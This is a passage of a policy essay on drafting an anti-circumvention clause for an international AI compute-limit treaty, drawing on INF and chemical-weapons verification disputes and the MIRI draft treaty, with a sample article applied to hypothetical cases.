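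The broad clause also raises a human rights problem for the engineer. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified, protects everyone's freedom to leave any country. It allows restrictions that are necessary for national security, but a ban on taking ordinary jobs abroad would be difficult to defend. Article IX of the MIRI draft proposes milder measures for researchers who have worked on restricted topics, including interviews and monitoring of their employment. Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, which suggests that A and B could also pay specialists to stay. None of these measures would stop her from remembering what she learned at D, and a treaty that tried to contain that knowledge would have to control conversations.

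In the last case, the MIRI draft would allow the bank's subscription, although its notes say that the parties could go further and cut non-parties off from online models and rented chips. Such a cutoff would do little to stop distillation while C's laboratories could still download open models, and D would lose every customer in C.

A safe harbour can become a loophole if a company arranges its business to fit the description. Companies cannot rely on the safe harbour if the catch-all always overrides it, but if the catch-all never does, D can build a forbidden project out of transactions that are each protected. A and B could resolve this by separating the company's liability from the government's. A cloud company that met the conditions would face no penalty for what it did before anyone warned it, but A would still have to make it stop once the run was discovered. D, which planned the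 arrangement, would get no protection.

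## How can parties raise suspicions without endless accusations?

Before anyone can make A stop a run in C, B has to discover the run and persuade somebody else that it happened. B will usually have only partial evidence, such as a satellite photograph, an odd contract or a remark by an engineer. If the treaty makes it hard to raise a suspicion, A can cheat without being challenged. If it makes accusations too easy, each government can answer a question with one of its own, and companies like D will spend their time explaining ordinary contracts. The United States and Russia accused each other of violating the INF Treaty, their 1987 ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, for six years before the treaty ended.

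### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty allowed missiles of the banned range on ships and aircraft. A party could even test a ship's missile on land, as long as it used a fixed launcher built only for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that American intelligence officials believe Russia used this exception to develop a banned weapon, the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. It had split a banned test into two that could each have been lawful, much as D splits a training run, and together they gave it a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a vehicle.

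The split delayed the accusation for years. The tests began in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, the American official responsible for arms control, told Congress that her government learned only late in the series that the missile was meant for use on land. The United States raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014. The treaty's inspections had ended in May 2001, so American inspectors had no right under the treaty to check on site.

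Either side could call a meeting of the treaty's Special Verification Commission, which discussed the missile in November 2016 and December 2017. The U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) counts more than 30 exchanges with Russian officials. It says the United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that built the missile. Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed. It acknowledged the missile after Washington published its Russian designation in late 2017, but said it could not fly beyond 500 kilometres. Russian officials had complained in 2014 that the Americans offered no details. Both accounts may be partly right, since Washington presumably held back anything that would reveal how it had watched the tests.

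The commission could help the two governments agree on procedures, as it did for inspections in 1989, but it had no power to establish a fact or order a remedy. The missile's range was also hard to establish, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before its fuel ran out, which nobody can see by looking at a parked missile. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. A limit measured in FLOP has the same weakness. Inspectors who obtain a model's weights can only estimate how much computation produced them, so records made during the training run are much better evidence.

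The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. The 9M729 was not President Trump's only reason, since he had also complained that China was building such missiles outside the treaty. After he announced his plan to withdraw in October 2018, neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019).

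### Russia's charges in return

Russia accused the United States of three violations. One accusation was that the Americans used rockets that flew like intermediate-range missiles as targets in missile defence tests. The United States had a good answer, because the treaty did not cover rockets that had never been designed or tested to deliver weapons.

The charge about armed drones was harder to dismiss because the treaty's wording supported it. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched ones that carry weapons over the forbidden distances. A large armed drone fits that definition. The Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the definition evidently covered drones, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014). The United States replied that a drone,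 unlike a missile, comes back and lands. That distinction is sensible, but the negotiators did not write it into the treaty in 1987, when neither side had such aircraft.

The third charge concerned the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States had installed a version in Romania for missile defence. Under the treaty, if a party tested one launcher with a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as banned. Washington said that its land launchers differed from those on ships, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Mk-41 had not fired ground-launched cruise missiles. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based Mk-41 in California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The test did little to reassure Moscow, although the Pentagon said this launcher was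 not set up like the one in Romania.

A joint statement could have settled the questions about drones and target rockets, and a visit or a visible modification might have settled the question about launchers. Russia wanted to trade an inspection of its own missile for an inspection in Romania, and Vladimir Putin proposed a similar exchange in October 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, but the treaty had already ended by then. In August 2025 Russia also dropped its voluntary promise not to deploy such missiles, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025).

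If B asks about D's rentals in C, A may reply with similar complaints about B's companies. The treaty should therefore require a separate answer to each question by its own deadline, and forbid either side from withholding an answer until the other has given one. The two governments could still bargain, but A could not answer with a countercharge.

The United States never charged Russia with violating the INF Treaty over its RS-26 missile, though some analysts called the missile a circumvention. The RS-26 flew about 5,800 kilometres in one successful test and about 2,050 kilometres in two others. A flight beyond 5,500 kilometres put a missile outside the treaty, even if its owner then aimed it at much closer targets. US senators had foreseen this in 1988, and the chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, told them that a single long flight would be enough. The State Department then added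 in a letter to the Senate that the missile might still count if it had flown the long distance in a different configuration, for example with fewer warheads. The letter did not indicate whether Moscow agreed. The exact rule prevented another quarrel but probably left a gap in the treaty. If A and B want a qualification like the State Department's, they should both agree to it, because one government's letter to its own parliament does not bind the other.

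### The quieter commission of the 1970s

The United States and the Soviet Union had handled suspicions better through the Standing Consultative Commission, which they created in 1972 for their first agreements on strategic arms. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent.

In 1973 the Soviet side complained that American crews were putting shelters over missile silos, which hid the work from satellites. The Americans said the shelters protected fresh concrete from the weather, and later cut them to about half their size. In 1975 the United States asked why the Soviet Union had operated an air defence radar during anti-ballistic missile tests, which the 1972 treaty restricted. The Soviet side said the radar had been used for range safety, and American observers soon saw the activity stop. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted,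 before the Americans had raised the issue, that they were late in dismantling about forty old missile launchers, and they finished the work within months.

In the first two cases the accused government changed its conduct without admitting a violation, which is much easier when the talks are private. Critics thought the Soviet Union was treated too leniently. By the time the radar stopped, it might already have collected the data Soviet engineers wanted. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, believed that the commission buried American complaints.

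The commission also failed to resolve a large violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, at a site where the 1972 treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration made the accusation public, and years of meetings produced nothing until the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989. The commission had worked when both governments wanted to keep the agreements and the accused could give way without losing much.

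A and B could use a similar body for arrangements that are still under way. If B privately asks about a contract between D and C's national laboratory, A can cancel it and avoid public embarrassment. Once a training run is complete, however, A can keep a copy of the weights while promising that it has none. A quiet settlement would have to cover the model too, for instance by putting it in a data centre where both sides' inspectors can see how it is used.

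### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspicious state a much stronger right. Any party can request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, and the other party cannot refuse. The convention's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

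No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing loses face, may have to reveal how it got its information, and can expect a demand in return. The convention's Executive Council can also discuss whether the request was an abuse and whether the state that made it should help pay for the inspection.

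An inspection that finds nothing can be embarrassing. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited in and around the Gulf for weeks until Saudi and Chinese officials, with American advisers, searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, and Chinese officials still mention the episode. A false alarm about a data centre would probably cause similar friction under an AI treaty between the two countries.

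States have sometimes used the convention's milder procedure, which requires a party to answer questions within ten days. In October 2021, 45 states asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, largely with questions to Western governments. The deadline ensured that Russia replied, but not that it answered the questions.

Nobody has used challenge inspections, but the possibility of one may have discouraged some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. Their lack of use does suggest that A and B should make their inspections routine wherever they can, because an inspector can visit every large data centre twice a year without accusing anyone.

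### Thirty-six hours, five days and a veto

Article XI of the MIRI draft borrows from the chemical convention but sets shorter deadlines. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. A complainant that is not satisfied with the answer can ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter and can request a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the council approves the inspection, the inspected state has 24 hours to grant access, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

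Even on this timetable, A could complete D's run before its answer was due. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10,000 H100s would finish the run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days. Requiring A to preserve its records from the moment it receives the complaint would help more than shortening the deadline. If the records then disappeared, that would itself be a breach.

The council is a bigger problem, because it can act only if the United States and China agree. Under the chemical convention, 31 of 41 members must vote to stop an inspection, whereas under the MIRI draft one vote is enough. A can therefore block B's request to inspect a site in A, or in its ally C if C has joined the treaty. The council also needs consensus to find a violation, order the surrender of chips or call for sanctions.

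The drafters are probably right to accept a veto over findings and penalties. They could still reverse the rule for inspections, so that a request goes ahead unless both members object. A and B would each face some unwelcome visits, but the draft limits these to 20 a year in any one country and requires both the inspected and the requesting state to approve the inspectors. The approval rule needs a deadline, or A could keep rejecting inspectors.

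If A vetoed a finding, B might still know that A was cheating, because the technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns and both would run their own verification efforts. B could try to leave, but Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which a departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. That condition makes sense for a state that wants to race ahead, but a state leaving because the other side cheated would in effect have to disarm first.

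### A presumption backed by force

As a last resort, Article XII of the draft also lets B launch cyber or military operations against anyone who is pursuing superintelligence or is about to. A single party can take these "Protective Actions", which also include seizing chips, but they must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions. The council reviews each action only afterwards and, since it needs consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

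Article XII applies only to activities "aimed at" superintelligence, but Article II(2)(a) presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation has that aim, so B would only need to prove that such a run took place. C could object that it cannot violate limits it never accepted, although Article XII expressly covers states outside the agreement. The drafters do not resolve that question, and C would have little chance to argue it once its data centre was under attack.

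The presumption is reasonable if the limit is a number that everyone measures in the same way, but dangerous if the limit depends on a disputed word. Suppose A and B add to Article IV a ban on circumventing the limit "in any other manner". B could then call D's sale of weights to C's laboratory a circumvention, call that a violation of Article IV, and treat the whole project as an attempt to build superintelligence. Each step is arguable, and the last one opens the way to sabotage. Adding up separate pieces of training creates the same danger on a smaller scale. The universities that update their open model every year would eventually pass the limit, and they would be presumed under the draft to want a superintelligence.

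In 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 left Iraq having to show that it no longer had banned weapons and gave it a month to submit a complete declaration. Iraq had destroyed much of its stock in 1991 without keeping full records, so it could not account for everything. The United States and Britain treated the gaps as evidence that it was hiding weapons, invaded in March 2003, and found no stockpiles. The invasion had other motives too, but the gaps gave its supporters one of their main public arguments.

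A and B should therefore not attach the presumption to any open-ended clause. A finding of circumvention could let B suspend chip sales, demand more monitoring or ask for an inspection, but it should never count as evidence of an aim to build superintelligence. The draft makes the threat of force explicit on the grounds that clear threats deter better. That argument supports precise triggers at least as much as the threat itself.

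### What inspectors could prove today

How much evidence the treaty can demand depends on how much B could find. Satellites can usually find an undisguised host with 10,000 H100s, because its rows of cooling towers are unusual for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that in one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above about that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

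If C tries to hide the site, even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better than the public research. Even so, B could not treat its failure to find a suspicious building as proof that no run took place.

If B did find the building, it would still have to learn what the chips had computed and for whom. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check, each of which could in principle work alone. Three are technical and use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that states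 could evade the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Their methods are also meant for projects that run thousands of AI chips for several months, which are larger than the one in C. Under the MIRI assumptions, 2,000 H100s would do about 10^25 FLOP in two months, ten times the limit that A and B chose.

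A training run divided among several sites is even harder to detect, because each site may look harmless. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. They also suggest limiting the data that can pass in and out of each group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links among themselves and an outside connection that carries users' questions and answers but is too slow for training. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing anyone's code. But since training methods such as DiLoCo exchange data only occasionally, the permitted speed would have to be very low. Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many AI agreements soon if they allowed enough physical access, though most of the methods the researchers list need years of research first.

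In the next few years, B might prove that a large undeclared site exists, or that a declared one has many unexplained chip-hours. B would probably need an insider to prove that A commissioned the work. Article X of the MIRI draft offers insiders asylum and voids contracts that forbid them to speak to the coalition. Those protections may do more against secret arrangements between A and C than any anti-circumvention clause.

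### Making weak complaints less attractive

Because B can prove so little, requiring strong evidence for every complaint would mostly protect cheats. Governments should be able to ask questions easily, with the standard of evidence rising as the consequences grow.

| Step | What B must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | A named place, company or contract and a reason for concern | A answers in five days and preserves the records |
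| Inspection | Dated evidence from two independent sources | Inspectors go in unless A and B both object |
| Finding of circumvention | Evidence that convinces an independent panel | B may suspend chip approvals until the arrangement ends |
| Use of force | Direct evidence of a dangerous project, never a circumvention finding alone | Article XII applies, with its other conditions |

A materiality test would keep trivial cases out of the later steps. If D's run used 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP because an engineer miscounted, a correction and an apology should be enough. Parties should still be free to ask about small breaches, because a deliberate one can be a way to check whether anyone is watching. James Mattis, the US defence secretary, said in 2017 that the 9M729 gave Russia no significant military advantage, but he also thought tolerating it could undermine other arms control agreements.

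Governments could settle some doubts before any money is spent. If D wants to build a large data centre in C, A could ask the technical body whether the plan complies, and B would see the request. The answer would protect A only if the facts A gave were complete and stayed true. Giving notice of an arrangement without asking for a ruling would protect A less, because B could still object to the terms, though it could no longer say that A had hidden the arrangement. Either step would expose D's plans to a foreign competitor's government, so the treaty should not treat a failure to ask as a sign of guilt.

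Shifting the burden of proof helps when A holds all the evidence, but the Iraqi case shows that the shift must be limited. The International Court of Justice took a middle course in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. It held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself reverse the burden of proof, but it let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence because Britain could not investigate there. B should get the same allowance for sites it cannot enter.

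Baker and colleagues point out that refusing to cooperate can itself be a breach. In 1993 North Korea refused inspectors access to two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste. The IAEA's board reported North Korea for non-compliance without having to prove what was there.

Someone still has to judge the evidence. Under Britain's general anti-abuse rule for taxes, which took effect in July 2013, the tax authority must put its case to an independent panel of tax specialists before it can apply the rule. Three of them consider the papers and give an opinion, which the authority need not follow but a court must take into account. The authority should also lose doubtful cases, because a scheme is abusive only if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. Britain decided against advance rulings, partly because a rule this narrow should not worry ordinary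 taxpayers.

The panel gave its first opinion only in July 2017, on a scheme that paid employees in gold to avoid tax. It has published few opinions since, and nearly all have gone against the taxpayers. The panel may be working as a filter, since officials who know that specialists will read the file have a reason to send only blatant cases. It may also be that the panel tends to agree with the tax authority. The published opinions can't show which explanation is right, because they leave out the cases that officials decided not to send. Even if the filter works, A could ignore a panel's opinion, whereas a taxpayer in Britain has to obey the courts.

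A similar panel would still give B a judgment that A cannot veto, which the MIRI draft does not provide. It might have five members, two chosen by each government and a chair from a third country. It could give a confidential opinion within two weeks and use the British test, so that B would win only if no reasonable government could regard A's arrangement as compatible with the treaty. If A rejected the opinion, B could publish it and suspend its own approvals of chip sales to A. The panel would put its doubts in writing, which would also discourage B from bringing weak cases.

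The treaty should set out the panel's appointments as carefully as its powers. The World Trade Organization's appeal body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of its judges. A and B should choose the panel and several substitutes when they sign, and let each member serve until a successor takes over.

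## What would a combined clause say, and how would it decide mixed cases?

A panel needs a text to apply, and the treaty between A and B still has only one sentence, which bans training above the limit. The article below would be added to the treaty. It is this reference's own illustration, and no government has proposed it. "The limit" is 10^24 FLOP, and an annex would define the other terms.

> 1. Each Party shall refrain from the following acts, and shall prohibit them by anyone on its territory and by its nationals, its companies and their subsidiaries anywhere: (a) conducting, funding, procuring or hosting any part of a training run above the limit; (b) supplying AI chips, remote access to chips or maintenance for any part of such a run; (c) privately transferring the weights of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP to anyone in a third state; (d) acquiring or using a model that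 anyone has trained above the limit since this Treaty entered into force. Acts (a) and (b) are breaches only if the person knew, or had reason to know, that the run would exceed the limit.

The list gives company lawyers and inspectors specific acts to check, and it also covers what A's companies do in C. Item (d) addresses the weakness of a ban on training alone, which lets A have someone else do the training.

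> 2. All computation that sets or changes a model's weights, or any earlier weights from which they derive, is part of one training run, regardless of who performs it, when or where. An earlier developer's computation does not count if the earlier and later developers are not under common control and share no plan, and the later one adds no more than 10^23 FLOP in total.

This stops D from splitting one training run into four. The earlier version of the rule counted computation that "contributes to" the weights. Read loosely, that would include the computation used to train every chatbot whose answers ended up in the new model's data.

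> 3. No Party shall take part in any other arrangement, in whatever form, if (a) one of the Party's main purposes is to obtain the benefit of a training run above the limit, or of several runs that together replace one, and (b) the arrangement gives the Party a material part of that benefit or contributes materially to the run. A contribution of at least a tenth of the run's computing or cost is always material.

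The catch-all is for schemes the drafters did not foresee. It depends only on the government's purpose, so D's sales staff can work from the list without worrying about how someone might read their motives.

> 4. No Party shall assume or keep any international obligation or undertaking that conflicts with this Article or requires that Party to assist conduct that paragraph 1 forbids. Annex A lists the arrangements on AI chips, computing and models that each Party had with third states on the day the Parties announced their negotiations, with yearly quantities. A Party may continue a listed arrangement up to its listed quantity for three years. A listing does not permit any act that paragraph 1 forbids, and it does not give a third state any right.

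B can object as soon as A signs a pact with C, before training starts. The annex prevents A from describing a much larger deal as an existing practice.

> 5. A company does not violate this Article by (a) renting out chips, if it identifies its customers, keeps records of their use and asks for an explanation once a customer has used 28,000 H100-hours; (b) selling one buyer chips worth no more than 16 H100s a year; (c) publishing the weights of a model within the limit, or selling access to it on terms open to the public; or (d) hiring anyone. This protection ends when the company learns that it is supporting a run above the limit. It does not cover a company that planned the run, and it does not release a Party from its duty to stop such a run.

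Without these safe harbours, a cautious cloud company would ask its government about every customer. The safe harbours protect only companies, so A cannot use D's clean paperwork as its own defence.

> 6. A Party that suspects a breach of this Article shall first ask the other Party about it privately. The other Party shall preserve its records from the moment it is asked and answer within five days, even if its own questions remain unanswered. If doubt remains, inspectors shall visit unless both Parties object, and the independent panel of the consultative commission shall give an opinion within two weeks. The complaining Party may suspend its approvals of chip sales if the panel finds that no reasonable government could regard the conduct as compatible with this Article. A finding under this Article is neither evidence of an aim to build superintelligence nor a ground for using force.

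If A breaches the treaty, B may respond with a countermeasure, which is a step that would normally break the treaty, such as withholding approvals. Paragraph 6 requires B to ask before taking one, and it keeps an argument about wording from becoming a reason for an attack.

### D continues an open model on C's chips

Suppose D downloads DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train before the treaty existed, and rents 1,000 H100s from a cloud company in C to train it further. D has no connection with DeepSeek. For the first 28 hours or so, D is within its allowance of 10^23 FLOP, and DeepSeek's computation does not count under paragraph 2. If D continues, the earlier computation counts, the total passes 4.1 × 10^24, and A is in breach unless it has prohibited the run and taken reasonable steps to enforce the ban.

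Paragraph 1 applies to A's companies abroad, so it makes no difference that the chips are in C. The 10^23 limit covers everything D adds "in total", so D cannot start again next month with a new allowance. The cloud company in C has made no promise to anyone, but if its chips came from A or B, A's and B's companies must stop maintaining them once they know about the run.

The commission would have to use its judgement if ten companies took turns training a model. Each adds 9 × 10^22 FLOP to the latest version and publishes the result for the next company to continue. Together they add 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times what one company may add. If they only downloaded each other's work, without a shared plan, the relay is lawful, and honest open development works the same way. If they agreed on a schedule, all the computation counts. The panel would look at messages, timing and common funding, and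 I expect it would get some of these cases wrong.

D could also use the rented chips to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a new model within the limit. The new weights would not derive from the old ones, so paragraph 2 would not connect the two models. Paragraph 3 would matter only if A's government were behind the project, and A could reply that the treaty lets everyone use the old model. Removing the catch-all would therefore change very little here, since the named prohibitions and the counting rule decide nearly everything.

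### C's project on chips that A sold earlier

C's national laboratory owns 5,000 H100s, which it bought from A's companies two years before the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, the laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes about a week on the assumptions of Scher and colleagues. A's defence ministry then receives the weights.

The sale itself is not a breach, because treaties do not normally apply to what a party did before they entered into force. A breaches paragraph 1(d) when its ministry takes the weights, and B does not have to show why A wanted them or who thought of the project. If A's engineers have serviced the chips since the treaty entered into force, and knew about the run, that is a separate breach. A cannot rely on Annex A, because a listing protects only the continuing supply of a declared quantity. If A already had an agreement to share C's results, paragraph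 4 required A to end it when the treaty entered into force.

The case is harder if the model never leaves C. A's ministry sends the laboratory a list of engineering problems, C's staff put them to the model, and A gets back a missile design. A will say it neither acquired nor used the model. The commission would then decide the case under paragraph 3, asking whether one of A's main purposes was to obtain the benefit of a forbidden run, and whether the design is a material part of that benefit. If A sent its list before the laboratory began training, or agreed the terms while the treaty was under negotiation, B has a good case. If A bought a finished missile that C offers to several countries, and C's engineers happened to use the model, B probably has no case.

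Without the catch-all, A could get every answer it wanted from the model as long as C's staff typed the questions. Drafters could add "output" to paragraph 1(d), but then A would be in breach whenever it bought a product that C had designed with the model's help, often without any way of knowing. I think the catch-all is a better way to handle such rare deals between A and C.

Even if B wins, its remedy is weak. It can suspend chip sales to A, but the model still exists in C, which broke no promise. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, argues that once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, states would have to monitor inference too, either by detecting forbidden uses or by verifying that chips run only approved models. It concludes that never training such a model would be far less burdensome. No anti-circumvention clause can cover a sale made before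 the treaty, so B should find out how many chips C has before signing.

### Forty universities and one model

Forty universities in ten countries train a language model together and plan to publish everything. Eight of the universities are in A, six are in B, and the other 26 are in eight third states. Each contributes 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which makes 2 × 10^24 in all.

Paragraph 2 treats this as one run at twice the limit, so A and B must both stop their universities from taking part. Good intentions and open publication don't change that. The catch-all doesn't apply, because no government is trying to obtain anything.

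The universities can reasonably object that training across distant sites wastes some computation. If the efficiency loss that Epoch AI cites kept growing at the same rate, forty sites would need about twice as much computation as one, so this model would be roughly as good as one trained at a single site with 10^24 FLOP. The sample article counts all operations performed, without adjusting for this loss. An adjustment would be fairer to the universities, but D would then claim it for every run that it spread across several buildings, and inspectors would have to check each claim.

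The commission has some discretion in judging what participants knew. If the project's website announced the target size, every participant had reason to know. But the organisers may have planned a run of 9 × 10^23 and extended it after the universities joined. In that case, a university that left when it heard of the extension would not have broken the rule, and a government that then checked its other universities would have done its duty. B could probably settle the matter by asking one question privately.

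The result is still awkward. The 26 universities in third states are free to continue, and if each contributes the same amount, they would reach 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP on their own. Once they publish the model, paragraph 1(d) forbids researchers in A and B to use it, although everyone else can. An exemption for models that anyone may download would be reasonable, because neither government gains anything that the other lacks. But it would also let A have C publish a model that A mainly wanted for itself. I would accept that risk for university research but not for the army, and the text would have to make that distinction.

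The universities could instead ask for an exception, which the United States or China could veto under the MIRI draft. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website requires a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council, so neither country could block the universities alone. But that version restricts research on distributed or decentralised training generally, not only the kinds that MIRI's newer text covers. The universities might therefore get permission to train the model and still need clearance to improve their training method.

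These answers all depend on the numbers in the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them, and only four specify thresholds. Those four ban training above 10^24, 10^25 or, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP. Under a 10^25 limit, C's project and the universities' model would both be lawful. The MIRI draft is the only one of the four with a numerical ban on large post-training runs, and the allowance that decides D's case comes from that draft.

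### What three drafts already contain

The drafts are the only useful comparison for most of these paragraphs. The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and it creates no duties specific to general-purpose models.

| Sample paragraph | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti |
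|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named prohibitions | In part: training and unapproved chip sales; funding and hosting only for banned research | In part: the same acts | In part: development, transfer, possession and use, but not funding or hosting |
| 2. Aggregation | In part: no pooling of undeclared chips, but no adding of separate runs | In part: the same rules | Implied, because the limit applies to a system |
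| 3. Catch-all | Only for superintelligence and for hiding chips | Only for superintelligence and for hiding chips | None |
| 4. Conflicting obligations | None | None | None |
| 5. Safe harbours | In part: small runs, small clusters and specific applications | In part: the same, and silence can approve a run | None for companies |
| 6. Consultation first | Yes, except in emergencies; either founder can block a finding | Yes, except in emergencies; a majority decides | Consultation without deadlines |

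Miotti's draft, the oldest and shortest, handles D's four runs best. It bans "systems" above a limit on the computation required to develop them, so it doesn't matter how many runs D used. But its definition of FLOP has a serious gap, because it covers only operations on 32-bit numbers and developers now train mostly with shorter ones. If lawyers converted by length, an 8-bit operation would count as a quarter of a FLOP, and D's 3 × 10^24 operations would count as 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If they did not convert, an 8-bit run would not count at all.

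MIRI's texts contain small catch-alls outside the training article. Under Article V, parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the duty to declare them, which is a purpose test with open wording. Article VIII of the newer text restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits. A drafter could extend the same idea to the training article in one sentence. The newer text also requires a party that discovers a run above the limit to report it and halt it until the technical body allows it to resume. The sample lacks this duty, and A and B should copy it, because an opinion under paragraph 6 can take nineteen days and many runs would be over by then.

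The website version would make D's task-splitting harder to notice. D would report each of its four runs to the treaty's agency, and a run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency extended the deadline. The agency would not tell other parties about declared runs unless it found a violation, so B would depend on the agency's staff to notice that each run began where the last one stopped. Under the newer text, B's own inspectors would see all four runs.

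B would do better under the website version once it suspected a violation. A majority of the council can order an inspection, so A has no veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats and the parties elect the other ten. If C joined and won a seat, it could vote on whether to inspect its own data centre, but it would have only one vote.

No draft includes paragraph 4, which is surprising because the nuclear treaties that MIRI's commentary cites as precedents include such a promise. The website version describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law", so the omission may be an oversight. Both MIRI texts say that several agreements would probably cover the different parts of the draft. That makes an anti-circumvention article more important and harder to place. If one agreement limited training and another governed chip sales, A could obey the second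 while helping C to defeat the first. The agreements would need to refer to each other or to one shared article.

A and B could put all six paragraphs into their own treaty when they sign it. Adding them later would depend on the amendment procedure. Under the newer MIRI text, the United States and China could adopt the article by agreement between themselves, and it would bind every other party. The website version requires every party to accept, and if the council recommends a change, one rejection within 90 days stops it. A state that earns money from hosting other countries' training runs would have a reason to reject this article.
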